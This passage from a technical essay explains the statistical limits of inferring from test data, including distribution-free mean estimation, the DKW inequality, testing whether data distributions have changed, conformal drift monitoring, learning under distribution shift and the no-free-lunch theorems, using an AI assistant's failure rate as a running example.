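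The mean of $P'$ is $\mu + \varepsilon(y'-\mu)$, which equals $y$. So on samples from $P'$ the interval must contain $y$ at least 95% of the time. But samples from $P$ and $P'$ differ with probability at most $n\varepsilon$, so on samples from $P$ the interval must contain $y$ with probability at least $0.95 - n\varepsilon$. Moving $y'$ further out makes $\varepsilon$ arbitrarily small, so on samples from $P$ the interval contains $y$ at least 95% of the time, although the mean of $P$ is $\mu$. The same argument works for numbers below $\mu$. Since $y$ could be any number, the expected length of the interval is infinite.

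As Romano and Wolf (2000) describe in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, methods that give finite intervals have zero guaranteed coverage over the whole family, which means that for some distributions their intervals almost always miss the mean.

Standard methods do fail in this way. *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level* considers the t-test, which compares a sample's average with its estimated standard error, on a variable that equals $p$ with probability $1-p$ and $-(1-p)$ with probability $p$. The true mean is 0. If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, then in 90% of samples of size 10,000 every observation equals $p$. The estimated standard error is then 0, and the test rejects the true mean of 0 in favor of a positive one. The actual false-alarm rate is therefore at least 90%, although the nominal rate is 5%.

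*You can't estimate the mean* lists some alternatives to estimating the mean directly. One can estimate the median, which barely moves when a tiny share of the probability shifts, or rule out very large values or very rare components in advance. But rare things are common in practice, according to the essay, so for the assistant the last option would assume away the problem.

Ruling out large values works well for failure rates, because each answer scores 0 or 1. If every outcome lies between 0 and 1, a change of $\varepsilon$ in total variation distance moves the average by at most $\varepsilon$. The distributions that a sample cannot tell apart then have nearly the same average. Angelopoulos and colleagues use an interval that is valid for every distribution with such outcomes, a property that statisticians call distribution-free:

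$$\hat{R} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the average in the sample and $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of error. For 10,000 requests and $\alpha = 0.05$, the margin is 1.4 percentage points, much wider than the usual 0.2 points, but statisticians have since narrowed the gap. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) shows that an interval devised by Norbert Gaffke, which is also valid at every sample size, becomes as narrow in large samples as theory allows. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) provides free software to compute it.

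Costs have a lower limit of zero but no obvious upper limit. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) covers tests that assume only that the values are not negative. Such tests can show that an average is high. If the average cost per request were at most one dollar, a randomly chosen request would have at most a 5% chance of costing 20 dollars or more, so a 20-dollar loss on a single request is evidence that the average is higher. But none of them can show that the average is low, as the company would want, because a rare enormous loss may be missing from the sample.

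Even with outcomes between 0 and 1, the sample constrains only the overall average. Suppose the engineers want the probability of failure on each particular request, and requests practically never repeat. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by drawing two possible true curves through the same data points, one smooth and the other with a tall spike where there is no observation. They prove that a distribution-free interval for the expected outcome at a new input must also contain the outcome itself at least 95% of the time. If the assistant failed at random on half of all requests, at least 90% of such intervals would have to run from 0 to 1. The engineers can get narrower intervals by estimating average failure rates for groups they define in advance. For the 1,000 long requests in the test, which had a failure rate of 5.5%, the formula gives a margin of about 4.3 percentage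 points.

Economists face the same difficulty when they measure the effect of summer school by comparing students just above and just below the test score that sends them there. A jump in later results at that score would show that summer school had an effect, but a steep continuous curve can produce nearly the same data. Bertanha and Moreira (2016), in *Impossible Inference in Econometrics*, show that no test can tell the two apart unless researchers limit how steep the curve may be. They present this as a reason to state such limits rather than to give up. The limit has to come from knowledge of the subject, because curves of any steepness can fit the sample.

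### Learning the whole distribution

A more ambitious aim is to estimate the probability of every event at once. The engineers would want the total variation distance between their estimate and $P$ to shrink to zero as the sample grows. Luc Devroye and László Györfi proved in 1990 that no method achieves this for every distribution. For any method, there is some $P$ for which the distance stays above 1/4 at every sample size, with probability 1.

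In Devroye and Gyorfi's proof, each observation is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. A hidden list marks every position as fixed or free. The digit at a fixed position is always 0, and the digit at a free position is decided by a fair coin toss. The probability that digit $k$ is 0 is therefore 1 if position $k$ is fixed and 1/2 if it is free. An estimate of 3/4 or less is wrong by at least 1/4 if the position is fixed, and a higher estimate is wrong by more than 1/4 if it is free. To keep its error below 1/4 for every $k$, a method has to classify every position correctly.

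After ten observations, a free position has shown only zeros with probability $1/2^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, and then looks fixed. After 10,000 observations this probability is only $1/2^{10000}$, but there are infinitely many positions, so some free ones still look fixed. If someone had made the hidden list by tossing coins, any method would be certain to misclassify some position at every sample size. For each method, therefore, there is at least one particular list on which it makes such an error at every sample size. This is worse than the mixture argument, where a large enough sample would have ruled out any given $Q$.

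Real requests are not endless, and if the number of possible requests is a finite $k$, their distribution can be estimated in total variation. But an error of $\eta$ requires a sample size on the order of $k/\eta^2$. Twenty-word requests from a vocabulary of 10,000 words allow $10^{80}$ combinations, so an error of 0.1 would take about $10^{82}$ observations. If the number of possible requests is unlimited, no error bound stated in advance can hold for every distribution, as *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer, 2020) notes. The paper derives bounds that depend on the sample itself, which can be informative if a few common requests make up most of the traffic.

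There is a further exception for numerical data. Devroye and Gyorfi show that a suitable histogram converges to $P$ in total variation whenever $P$ has a density, meaning that its probabilities are areas under some curve, which may have any shape. This condition is weak, but the sample cannot confirm that $P$ meets it.

Suppose someone draws a trillion numbers from a distribution with a density and writes them on a list, and every later observation is a random choice from that list. The list gives probability 1 to a set of numbers that has probability 0 under the original distribution, so the two distributions are at total variation distance 1. Anyone who had the list could distinguish them with one observation. Without the list, the only clue is a repeated number, and the chance of a repeat among 10,000 observations is about 1 in 20,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this construction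 in their proof about individual inputs.

### The cumulative curve

In 1956, the same year as Bahadur and Savage's theorem, Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published a much more encouraging result. It applies when each observation has a numerical value, such as the length of a request in words. The cumulative distribution function $F(t)$ is the probability that this value is at most $t$, and $F_n(t)$ is the proportion of the sample with a value of at most $t$. If 6,200 of the 10,000 test requests have at most 50 words, then $F_n(50) = 0.62$. The graph of $F_n$ is a curve that climbs from 0 to 1.

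Their inequality limits the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The original version contained an unspecified constant. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, showed that the constant can be 2 and that no smaller value will do, which gives

$$\Pr\Big(\sup_t |F_n(t) - F(t)| > \delta\Big) \le 2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with $n = 10{,}000$ gives $\delta = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000} \approx 0.014$. So with at least 95% confidence, the observed proportion is within 1.4 percentage points of the true one at every length at once. This is the same margin the earlier formula gave for a single average. The inequality requires only i.i.d. data, so it holds whether or not the distribution has a density. It is a standard tool for statistical tests, and *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky--Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Massart Inequality*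 (Le Boudec, 2026) gives a simpler proof of it.

The curve also shows why estimating a mean requires a limit on how large the values can be. With a gap of 0.014, more than 1% of the true distribution can lie beyond the largest observed value, and the inequality does not restrict how far beyond. If all values lie between 0 and 1, this has little effect on the mean, because Romano and Wolf prove that two such distributions whose curves are within $\delta$ of each other also have means within $\delta$. If the values have no limit, that 1% can put the mean anywhere, as Bahadur and Savage's theorem implies.

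### Two meanings of "identify"

The encouraging result and the discouraging ones are compatible because they measure closeness differently. The gap between cumulative curves depends only on events of the form "at most $t$", while total variation covers every event. *Distribution estimation with small measurement errors* states that the empirical distribution gives consistent estimates for all intervals, but that no method does so for all sets.

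The empirical distribution can be close to the true distribution by one measure and as far from it as possible by another. With 10,000 draws from a continuous distribution, the empirical cumulative distribution function is probably within 0.014 of the true one everywhere, yet the total variation distance between the two distributions is 1. This is because the empirical distribution assigns probability 1 to the next value being one of the 10,000 already drawn, while the true distribution assigns that event probability 0.

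Under the first measure, a sample identifies a distribution approximately, and the engineers can calculate in advance how many observations they need. The sample does not identify the distribution exactly, because infinitely many curves fit inside a band of width 0.028, including those of $P$ and of $Q$, under which 1 in 100,000 requests is dangerous. Under total variation, identifying a distribution would mean being approximately right about the probability of every event, including events nobody has thought of. No sample size guarantees that for every distribution.

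The stricter measure is not always better. Bertanha and Moreira compare continuous distributions with distributions over rational numbers. Total variation separates them completely, and checking whether the observations are rational is a perfect test. But a value in a real data set may be rational only because somebody rounded it, so the test would detect a difference of no interest.

The engineers can estimate the assistant's failure rate without identifying $P$. They only need the probability of a single event, "the assistant fails on this request", and that event was fixed before they drew the sample because the assistant was already finished. For the look-up program's perfect training score, the event is "this request is in the sample", which nobody can fix before drawing the sample.

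## Why sameness of past and future data can be refuted but not verified

An estimate of the assistant's failure rate under $P$ helps the company only if later requests also come from $P$. Whether evidence can establish this depends partly on the standard for establishing a statistical claim. A random sample hardly ever contradicts such a claim outright, since a fair coin can land heads a thousand times in a row. In *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, Genin and Kelly (2017) define a standard that allows for chance and prove which hypotheses meet it.

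### Verifiable and refutable hypotheses

Genin and Kelly begin with an example that does not involve chance. If an unknown computer program will eventually halt, someone watching it can verify this by waiting until it does. Seeing it halt would also refute the claim that it will run forever, but no amount of waiting can verify that claim.

With random samples, a method needs some room for error. Suppose it examines $n$ observations and either accepts a hypothesis $H$ or withholds judgement. Then $H$ is verifiable if, for every permitted error rate $\alpha$ above zero, there is a method for which

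1. if $H$ is false, the probability of accepting it is at most $\alpha$ at every sample size, and
2. if $H$ is true, the probability of accepting it approaches 1 as the sample grows.

A hypothesis is refutable if its negation is verifiable.

Take the hypothesis that a coin's probability of heads, its bias, is exactly 0.5. This is refutable. To verify that the bias is above 0.5, for example, one can accept that claim whenever the proportion of heads exceeds 0.5 by at least

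$$t_n = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{\pi^2 n^2}{6\alpha}},$$

a margin from Genin and Kelly's proof. For $\alpha = 0.05$ it is about 3.3 percentage points after 10,000 tosses and 0.4 points after a million. If the bias is not above 0.5, the chances of a mistake at all the different sample sizes add up to at most 5%. Because the margin shrinks towards zero, the method will sooner or later detect any bias above 0.5, however slight. A matching rule detects biases below 0.5.

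No finite number of tosses can verify that a coin's bias is exactly 0.5. Consider coins with bias $0.5 + 1/2^k$. When $k = 24$, the bias differs from 0.5 by about 0.00000006, and the total variation distance between 10,000 tosses of this coin and 10,000 tosses of a fair one is at most 0.0006. A method that accepts "exactly 0.5" for the fair coin 95% of the time therefore wrongly accepts it for this coin at least 94.9% of the time. To keep its error rate at or below 5% for every $k$, the method can accept the hypothesis at most 5% of the time even when the coin is fair. The same argument works for larger samples, with a larger $k$.

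Genin and Kelly's theorem generalises this example. It states that a hypothesis is verifiable if and only if it is open in the weak topology. A hypothesis is open in this sense if, for each distribution it is true of, there is a finite list of observable events such that the hypothesis is also true of every distribution that gives those events close enough probabilities. "The bias is above 0.5" is open, because if the true bias is 0.51, then every bias between 0.505 and 0.515 satisfies it too. "The bias is exactly 0.5" is not open, because any other bias, however close to 0.5, makes it false. "The bias is between 0.49 and 0.51" is open, so a large enough sample can verify that a coin is approximately fair.

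The theorem's technical conditions are roughly that a countable list of yes-or-no checks can locate an observation as precisely as one likes, and that no candidate distribution gives positive probability to the boundary between yes and no on any check. Coin tosses meet these conditions, and so do numerical measurements whose distributions have densities.

The exact hypothesis does meet a weaker standard, which requires only that a method eventually settle on the truth, because one can keep believing that the coin is fair until the tosses refute it. But like Reichenbach's straight rule, this method is guaranteed to succeed only in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) quotes William James's remark that "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer.

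Genin and Kelly's framework assumes i.i.d. data, so their theorem cannot be used to determine whether the i.i.d. assumption is verifiable. It does apply to the narrower question of whether test requests and later requests have the same distribution. Suppose the test requests are i.i.d. from $P$ and the later requests are i.i.d. from $Q$. If the engineers pair each test request with a later one, the pairs are i.i.d., and "$P = Q$" is a hypothesis about the distribution of pairs. Like "exactly 0.5", it becomes false with the slightest change to $Q$, so it is refutable but not verifiable. Even refuting it requires observing some later requests.

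### Before any later data exist

When the company decides whether to release the assistant, it has no sample from $Q$. Two processes might produce the requests. In the steady process, every request comes from $P$. In the switching process, the first 10,000 come from $P$ and the rest from $Q$. Both give the 10,000 test requests the same joint distribution, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of the test data is 0. The inequality that Larsson and colleagues use then implies that the false-alarm rate and miss rate of any test for the switch add up to at least 1, which is the sum that a coin toss achieves without using the data.

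A large enough test will reveal a rare kind of dangerous request mixed into the same source, but no test, however large, can detect a change in the source that happens after the last test request.

The engineers might argue that a source that has been steady for 10,000 requests is unlikely to change at the next one, but this requires an assumption about how changes happen. The simplest is that the distribution has the same probability $c$ of changing at each request. Under this assumption, even if the engineers could recognise any change immediately, a test of 10,000 requests could easily contain no changes while the next 10 million contained several, as with the rare dangerous requests. Assuming that $c$ is constant is also a uniformity assumption, about changes instead of requests, so Hume's argument applies to it too.

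### Once some later data have arrived

After release, the company can collect later requests, for instance through random checks, and compare them with the test requests. In *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, Hore and Barber (2026) study what such a comparison can establish, assuming only that the samples from each of $P$ and $Q$ are i.i.d.

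Finite samples can show that $P$ and $Q$ differ. The total variation distance between them is at least the gap between the probabilities they give to any one event, and samples can be used to estimate those probabilities well if the engineers chose the event in advance. Suppose 10% of the test requests were long, and 50% of 10,000 later requests are. Allowing about 1.5 percentage points of error on each proportion, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the distance is at least 0.37.

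Finding no difference between the samples does not show that $P$ and $Q$ are the same. In a permutation test, a statistician repeatedly shuffles the labels "test" and "later" among the requests and checks how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. This limits false alarms without assumptions about the distributions, but the test may miss a real difference because it is insensitive to it. To certify that $P$ and $Q$ are similar, the engineers need an upper bound on the distance between them, a number computed from the two samples that is at least as large as the true distance 95% of the time, whatever $P$ and $Q$ are.

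Hore and Barber prove that for continuous distributions, in which no single value has positive probability, every such bound must equal 1, the largest possible distance, at least 95% of the time, even if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. This makes the bound useless, because one could do as well by ignoring the data and reporting 1 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise.

The proof again uses a long list of values drawn from $P$, like the trillion numbers in the earlier example:

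1. Suppose the test sample comes from random choices on a list of $N$ such values instead of from $P$. The list has probability 0 under $Q$, so the distance between the list's distribution and $Q$ is 1.
2. The bound has to be valid for every pair of distributions, including this one, so it must equal 1 at least 95% of the time.
3. A sample of size $n$ from the list looks just like a sample from $P$ unless some entry comes up twice, which has probability at most $n(n-1)/2N$.
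4. On real samples from $P$, then, the bound must equal 1 with probability at least $0.95 - n(n-1)/2N$. Since $N$ can be as large as one likes, the probability is at least 0.95.

The argument holds for samples of any size, even when each observation is a single number, so neither more data nor simpler data would make the bound useful.

Written requests are discrete, so the same request can arrive twice. If there are only $K$ possible requests, a large enough sample can support a useful bound. But Hore and Barber cite results showing that merely telling identical distributions from ones a fixed distance apart can take on the order of $K^{2/3}$ observations. With $10^{80}$ possible twenty-word requests, that is roughly $10^{53}$ observations, so in practice the engineers are no better off than with continuous data.

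### Betting against exchangeability

Requests arrive one at a time, and the company wants to detect a change quickly. If its engineers ran an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day, they would almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. A newer kind of test avoids this by measuring evidence as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis being tested. Here the hypothesis is that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. I.i.d. data are exchangeable, so evidence against exchangeability is also evidence against the i.i.d. assumption.

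Vovk, Petej and colleagues describe the method in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021). They give each new case a score, such as the difference between the correct answer and the system's prediction. They then rank this score among all the scores so far, using a random number to break ties, and express the rank as a number $p$ between 0 and 1. If the data are exchangeable, the newest score is equally likely to have any rank, and the successive values of $p$ are independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1.

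The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the values will not be spread evenly. For example, a bet on small values multiplies the capital by $1.5 - p$, where $p$ is the next value, so the multiplier is 1.4 if $p = 0.1$ and 0.6 if $p = 0.9$. If the values are spread evenly, the multiplier averages 1 and the gambler should expect no profit. If a change in the data keeps producing values near 0.1, the capital passes 100 after fourteen bets. A good strategy moves money between bets on small and large values according to which have been winning.

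Mathematicians call the capital in a fair game a martingale, and this particular kind a conformal test martingale. By an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, a nonnegative martingale $S_n$ that starts at 1 satisfies

$$\Pr(S_n \ge C \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{C}.$$

*Betting on Moments* (Szabadváry, 2026) explains that if the engineers raise an alarm when the capital reaches 100, the probability of ever raising a false one is at most 1%. They can check the capital after every request without weakening this guarantee.

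Vovk and colleagues tried the method on a data set of wines with quality ratings. They trained prediction algorithms on white wines and then gave them either more white wines or red ones. The capital for one widely used algorithm rose to around $10^{70}$ with red wines and fell with white wines.

The speed of detection depended heavily on the score. In repeated runs with an alarm threshold of 100, the median alarm came after 29 red wines when the score was a wine's distance from the nearest training example, and after 70 when it was the rating minus a random forest's prediction. When the score was the absolute error of another algorithm's prediction, the median was 720, and at least a quarter of the runs raised no alarm within 1,000 red wines.

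The capital falls in the white-wine runs as a side effect of betting, so the fall is not growing evidence that nothing had changed. A gambler who meets $p = 0.1$ and then $p = 0.9$ multiplies the capital by 1.4 and then by 0.6, which leaves 0.84. Such losses accumulate in almost any long run of evenly spread values, and they make a later change harder to detect because the gambler first has to win the money back. Vovk and colleagues therefore also use procedures that compare the current capital with its earlier values. These react better to late changes, but they limit how often false alarms occur, not the chance of ever having one.

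A monitor can also fail to detect a very large change. *Conformal Blindness* (Szabadváry, 2026) gives an example with two numerical variables, an input $x$ and an outcome $y$, where $y$ rises by half a unit on average for each unit of $x$. The score was the probability density of $y$ given $x$, which is the best possible score for prediction. When the averages of $x$ and $y$ moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the capital passed $10^{255}$. When they moved to (20, 10) instead, the capital did not rise, although a plot shows two separate clouds of points. The second change preserved the relation between $x$ and $y$, so the scores had the same distribution as before, and no betting strategy based on them could have profited.

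In this example the system's predictions remained as accurate as before, so an engineer who cared only about them lost nothing. A monitor that raises no alarm is therefore some evidence about the aspects of the data that its score reflects, but not evidence that the distribution is the same. If the system keeps adapting while it runs, an alarm may be due to that adaptation and not to any change in what users send. As *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) discusses, the guarantee assumes exchangeable scores, and such a system produces its own scores.

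### Why no test catches every change

A better strategy or score will not remove the problem. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing exchangeability* that there are too many ways for data to be non-exchangeable, and that some leave almost no evidence. For example, if the first coin toss in an endless sequence has one bias and all the others have another, the sequence is not exchangeable. But only the first toss carries information about that toss's bias, so more tosses cannot make detection reliable.

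Ramdas and colleagues also prove that if a gambler sees the coin tosses themselves, and the game may not favour the gambler under any exchangeable distribution, then the gambler's capital can never rise. A bet on heads would be favourable if the coin's bias were 0.9, and a bet on tails would be favourable if it were 0.1, so the rules have to exclude both. Conformal tests avoid this problem by withholding the tosses and showing the gambler only the values of $p$. Exchangeability determines the distribution of those values whatever the coin's bias, so there are fair bets on them.

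Another approach is to look only for a particular kind of departure from exchangeability. Ramdas and colleagues consider Markov sequences, in which the probability of heads depends on the previous toss. They measure the evidence by dividing the probability that a weighted average of Markov models gives to the observed tosses by the highest probability that any single coin with independent tosses could give them. Twenty tosses that alternate perfectly between heads and tails give a ratio of about 17,000. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that the ratio ever gets that high is at most about 1 in 17,000. The ratio obeys the same limit on false alarms as the capital in a fair game, although it isn't a martingale. It also eventually detects any Markov sequence that is not exchangeable. However, this approach requires an assumption about what form the change will take.

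The general criterion of Larsson and colleagues compares mixtures of the distributions that each hypothesis allows. In its exact form, it adds to each set of mixtures all their limits, meaning anything they can approximate so well that the alarm rate of every test is nearly the same. A test can do better than chance if and only if the enlarged sets are a positive total variation distance apart. Tests can bring the sum of the worst-case error rates arbitrarily close to 1 minus that distance, but not below it.

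One of their examples shows why mixtures and limits matter. A machine displays a number between 0 and 1. Under one hypothesis it always displays the same unknown number, and under the other it picks a new number at random each time. Any particular fixed-number machine is at distance 1 from the random machine. Yet no test based on a single display does better than chance, because if the fixed number had been chosen at random, the first display would have the same distribution under both hypotheses. Two displays are enough for a perfect test, because the second always matches the first if the number is fixed and differs from it with probability 1 if the numbers are random.

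Hore and Barber's proof relies on the same effect, but uses a long list of numbers instead of a single number. With enough data, the engineers could refute the hypothesis that their data come from one particular list. They cannot rule out every list, because for any sample size some lists are long enough that repeats are unlikely.

### Settling for a weaker claim

The list and the original distribution differ only at a very fine scale, and the company has little reason to care about such differences. Hore and Barber therefore propose the blurred total variation distance, which ignores them. They add a small random number, of typical size $h$, to each observation from both distributions and take the total variation distance between the results. Even modest blurring makes a trillion-entry list of single numbers almost identical to the distribution it came from.

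For this distance there is an upper bound that is valid for all $P$ and $Q$. With $n$ observations from $P$ and $m$ from $Q$, one computes the blurred distance between the two samples and adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)}.$$

For samples of 10,000 each and $\alpha = 0.05$, this margin is about 0.017. If the blurred samples are 0.03 apart, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the blurred distributions are at most 0.047 apart. They need no further assumptions, but they have to choose $h$. As $h$ shrinks, the measure approaches the ordinary distance, for which no useful bound exists. Increasing $h$ makes the measure less able to distinguish between distributions. If the engineers assume that $P$ and $Q$ have sufficiently smooth densities, the blurred and ordinary distances differ by an amount of order $h$, so they can bound the ordinary distance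 too.

The method works much less well when each observation consists of many numbers. Points in many dimensions tend to lie far apart, so a little blurring does not make the samples overlap, and their blurred distance can be close to 1 even when $P = Q$. Hore and Barber prove that no other assumption-free bound does better when the data spread across all the dimensions and $h$ is small. In a simulation with 20 dimensions and 200 observations per sample, they could hardly distinguish identical distributions from different ones when the data varied in every direction, but they could when the data lay close to a single line. To use the method on written requests, the engineers would have to turn each request into a few numbers, and they would learn nothing about differences that those numbers leave out.

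### Certifying one predictor instead

The company mainly wants to know whether its assistant will work on later requests, which can be true even if the distribution has changed. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study this question directly. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the sample and that of the data met later. Their learner receives training examples with correct labels and later examples without labels. It then either rejects, or accepts and outputs a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

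- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the later distribution is at most a chosen $\varepsilon$.
- Completeness: if the training inputs and the later inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

These conditions require assumptions about the training data and the rule the learner is trying to find, but not about how the later inputs are distributed. In one basic case, the training inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and an input's correct label depends on which side of a flat boundary through the origin it is on. The same boundary must also determine the later labels.

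In that case, the training data narrow down the position of the boundary but leave a thin region where the remaining possible boundaries give different labels. The learner checks how many of the later inputs fall in that region. If few do, all the remaining boundaries give nearly the same labels to the later inputs, so the classifier must be nearly right on them. The learner could correctly accept even if the later inputs were all copies of a single point far from the boundary, which would put their distribution at total variation distance 1 from the training distribution.

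Acceptance therefore does not verify that the distributions are the same, but rejection is a sign that they differ. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) turns a learner that rejects into a procedure that distinguishes training inputs from later ones at least slightly better than chance.

Checking this one consequence of sameness can also take far less data and computation than checking sameness itself. Klivans and colleagues note that even in simple cases, testing whether two distributions are close takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while their learners run efficiently for several standard kinds of rule. But for some broader classes of rule, they prove that any learner with these guarantees needs exponential time, although faster algorithms exist for ordinary learning without distribution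 shift.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the approach to neural networks and the prediction of numerical values. The original completeness condition guarantees acceptance only when the input distributions are identical, so a learner might reject after a trivial change. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an algorithm that also accepts, with high probability, when the distributions are within a chosen total variation distance. According to *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), similar methods now test assumptions about the distribution's shape and label errors. That paper applies the idea to algorithms that test properties of data instead of learning from them.

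These guarantees concern the distribution that supplied the later examples, so they no longer hold if the inputs change again. They also depend on the labels. When no rule fits both data sets perfectly, the achievable error depends on $\lambda$, the smallest sum of error rates on the training and later distributions that any single available rule achieves. Klivans and colleagues prove that no learner of this kind can avoid an error that grows in proportion to $\lambda$, and unlabelled examples do not show how large $\lambda$ is.

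The spam filter whose labels reverse in 2030 is an extreme case. If people send the same emails as before, every rule's error rates before and after the change add up to 1, so $\lambda = 1$ and the guarantee allows any error rate. Because the emails have not changed, the completeness condition requires the learner to accept. The engineers could discover the reversal only by getting correct labels for some of the new emails.

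## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Even when past and future data come from the same distribution, a learning method must make predictions for inputs that were missing from its training sample. In the 1990s the computer scientists David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved theorems about these predictions. Wolpert called them "no-free-lunch" theorems, a name he credited to his colleague David Haussler. Concluding from them that no learning algorithm is better than any other requires an extra assumption that is hard to defend, though many people take the theorems alone to show it.

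### Three days of oatmeal

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) starts with a small example. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on each of three mornings and guesses beforehand whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories, from TTT to NNN. An algorithm here is a rule that gives a guess for every past the person might have seen. There are seven such pasts (no bowls yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN) and two possible guesses for each, so there are $2^7 = 128$ algorithms.

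An algorithm's error is the share of its three guesses that are wrong. The table gives the errors of two algorithms that both guess T on the first day. After that, one guesses the previous day's result and the other guesses the opposite.

| History | Same as yesterday | Opposite of yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2/3 |
| TTN | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| TNT | 2/3 | 0 |
| TNN | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| NTT | 2/3 | 2/3 |
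| NTN | 1 | 1/3 |
| NNT | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NNN | 1/3 | 1 |

Both have error 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three and 1 in one, and so do the other 126 algorithms. This is because, for any algorithm, exactly one history produces each pattern of right and wrong guesses. For example, the pattern right, wrong, right comes from the history that agrees with the algorithm's guess on the first day, contradicts it on the second and agrees with it on the third. Of the eight patterns, one has no wrong guesses, three have one, three have two and one has three, so the eight histories divide the same way. Averaged over the histories, every algorithm has an error of 1/2, the same as tossing a coin.

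### The theorem for classification

Wolpert and Schaffer worked with classification, where the task is to label an input from its features. Suppose a bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. There are then eight kinds of bowl and $2^8 = 256$ ways to label them as tasty or not. If the training data cover six kinds, four of the 256 labellings agree with the data. Whatever labels an algorithm gives the two remaining kinds, both are right under one of these four labellings, one is right under two of them, and neither is right under the last. The error on the unseen kinds, averaged over the four labellings, is again 1/2.

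The full theorem allows the same input to have different labels on different occasions. Let $p_x$ be the probability that input $x$ has the label "tasty", and suppose that each $p_x$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the values for the other inputs. Let $A(S)$ be the classifier that algorithm $A$ produces from a sample $S$, and let $R_{\text{unseen}}$ be its probability of error on a new case whose input is not in $S$. Then, for every algorithm and every sample size smaller than the number of possible inputs,

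$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{unseen}}(A(S))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where the average is over both the values of $p_x$ and the samples. This holds however common or rare the various inputs are. The inductive hypothesis is true throughout.

Most learning theorists measure error on all cases, including repeats of training inputs, and by that measure the algorithms are not equal. Suppose all eight kinds of bowl are equally common and each always has the same label. An algorithm that memorises its six examples gets those right and has an average error of 1/2 on the other two, so its average error over all cases is 1/8. An algorithm that ignores its examples has an average error of 1/2. Wolpert prefers to count only unseen cases, which gives no credit for memorising. When there are very many possible inputs, repeats are rare and the two measures give nearly the same result. Sterkenburg and Grünwald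 cite a bound for inputs made up of 40 yes-or-no features, with all combinations equally likely. For samples of under a million, the two measures differ on average by less than about one in a million.

### The sceptical reading

Wolpert summed up his results by writing that all algorithms are equivalent on average. Some readers conclude that all algorithms are equally unjustified, which would be an even stronger scepticism than Hume's. Their argument has four premises:

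1. Averaged over all learning situations, with each counting equally, every algorithm has the same expected error on unseen cases.
2. Before seeing any data, nobody has a reason to count some situations more than others.
3. Experience cannot supply a reason, because inferring the next problem from earlier ones is itself a learning problem.
4. An algorithm is justified only if there is a reason to expect it to do better than its rivals.

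The conclusion would apply even to cross-validation, a standard way of choosing among algorithms. In its simplest form, engineers hold back part of their data, train each candidate on the rest and choose the one with the fewest errors on the held-back part. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) compares this with anti-cross-validation, which chooses the candidate with the most errors. Both procedures turn a training set into predictions, so both count as algorithms in the theorem's sense and have the same average error on unseen cases.

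Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) support the third premise with a proof in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. They treat whole problems as the inputs and the correct solutions as the labels. By the same counting argument, after any number of solved problems, each possible solution to the next one is compatible with equally many of the remaining ways to assign solutions to problems.

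An imaginary population of creatures shows how the no-free-lunch theorems apply to evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed answer to every question it might meet, and it survives the day if its answer to that day's question is right. If the first generation contains every possible set of answers equally often, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Natural selection can strengthen a bias that the population already has, but it cannot create one if every set of answers is equally common at the start.

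### Counting every situation equally

The sceptical argument depends most on its second premise. Suppose someone has eaten 1,000 tasty bowls in a row. Only two histories of 1,001 days are still possible, one where the next bowl is tasty and one where it is not. If both count equally, the probability of a tasty bowl is 1/2, as it would be even after a million tasty bowls. Counting all histories equally therefore means assuming that nobody can learn anything from experience, so it is no surprise that all algorithms tie. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues made this criticism in 1995, soon after the theorems appeared, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse it.

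Counting every history equally is not a neutral starting point either. Laplace's rule of succession instead treats every rate of tasty bowls as equally likely, and after 1,000 tasty bowls it gives the next one a probability of 1,001/1,002 of being tasty. A person with no reason to favour any possibility could start from either assumption, but past bowls are evidence about the next one only under Laplace's.

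Wolpert replies that the uniform distribution is a tool for proving things and not a belief about the world. If $P(f)$ is the probability that $f$ is the true rule linking inputs to labels, then an algorithm's expected error is

$$\sum_f P(f)\,\text{err}(A, f).$$

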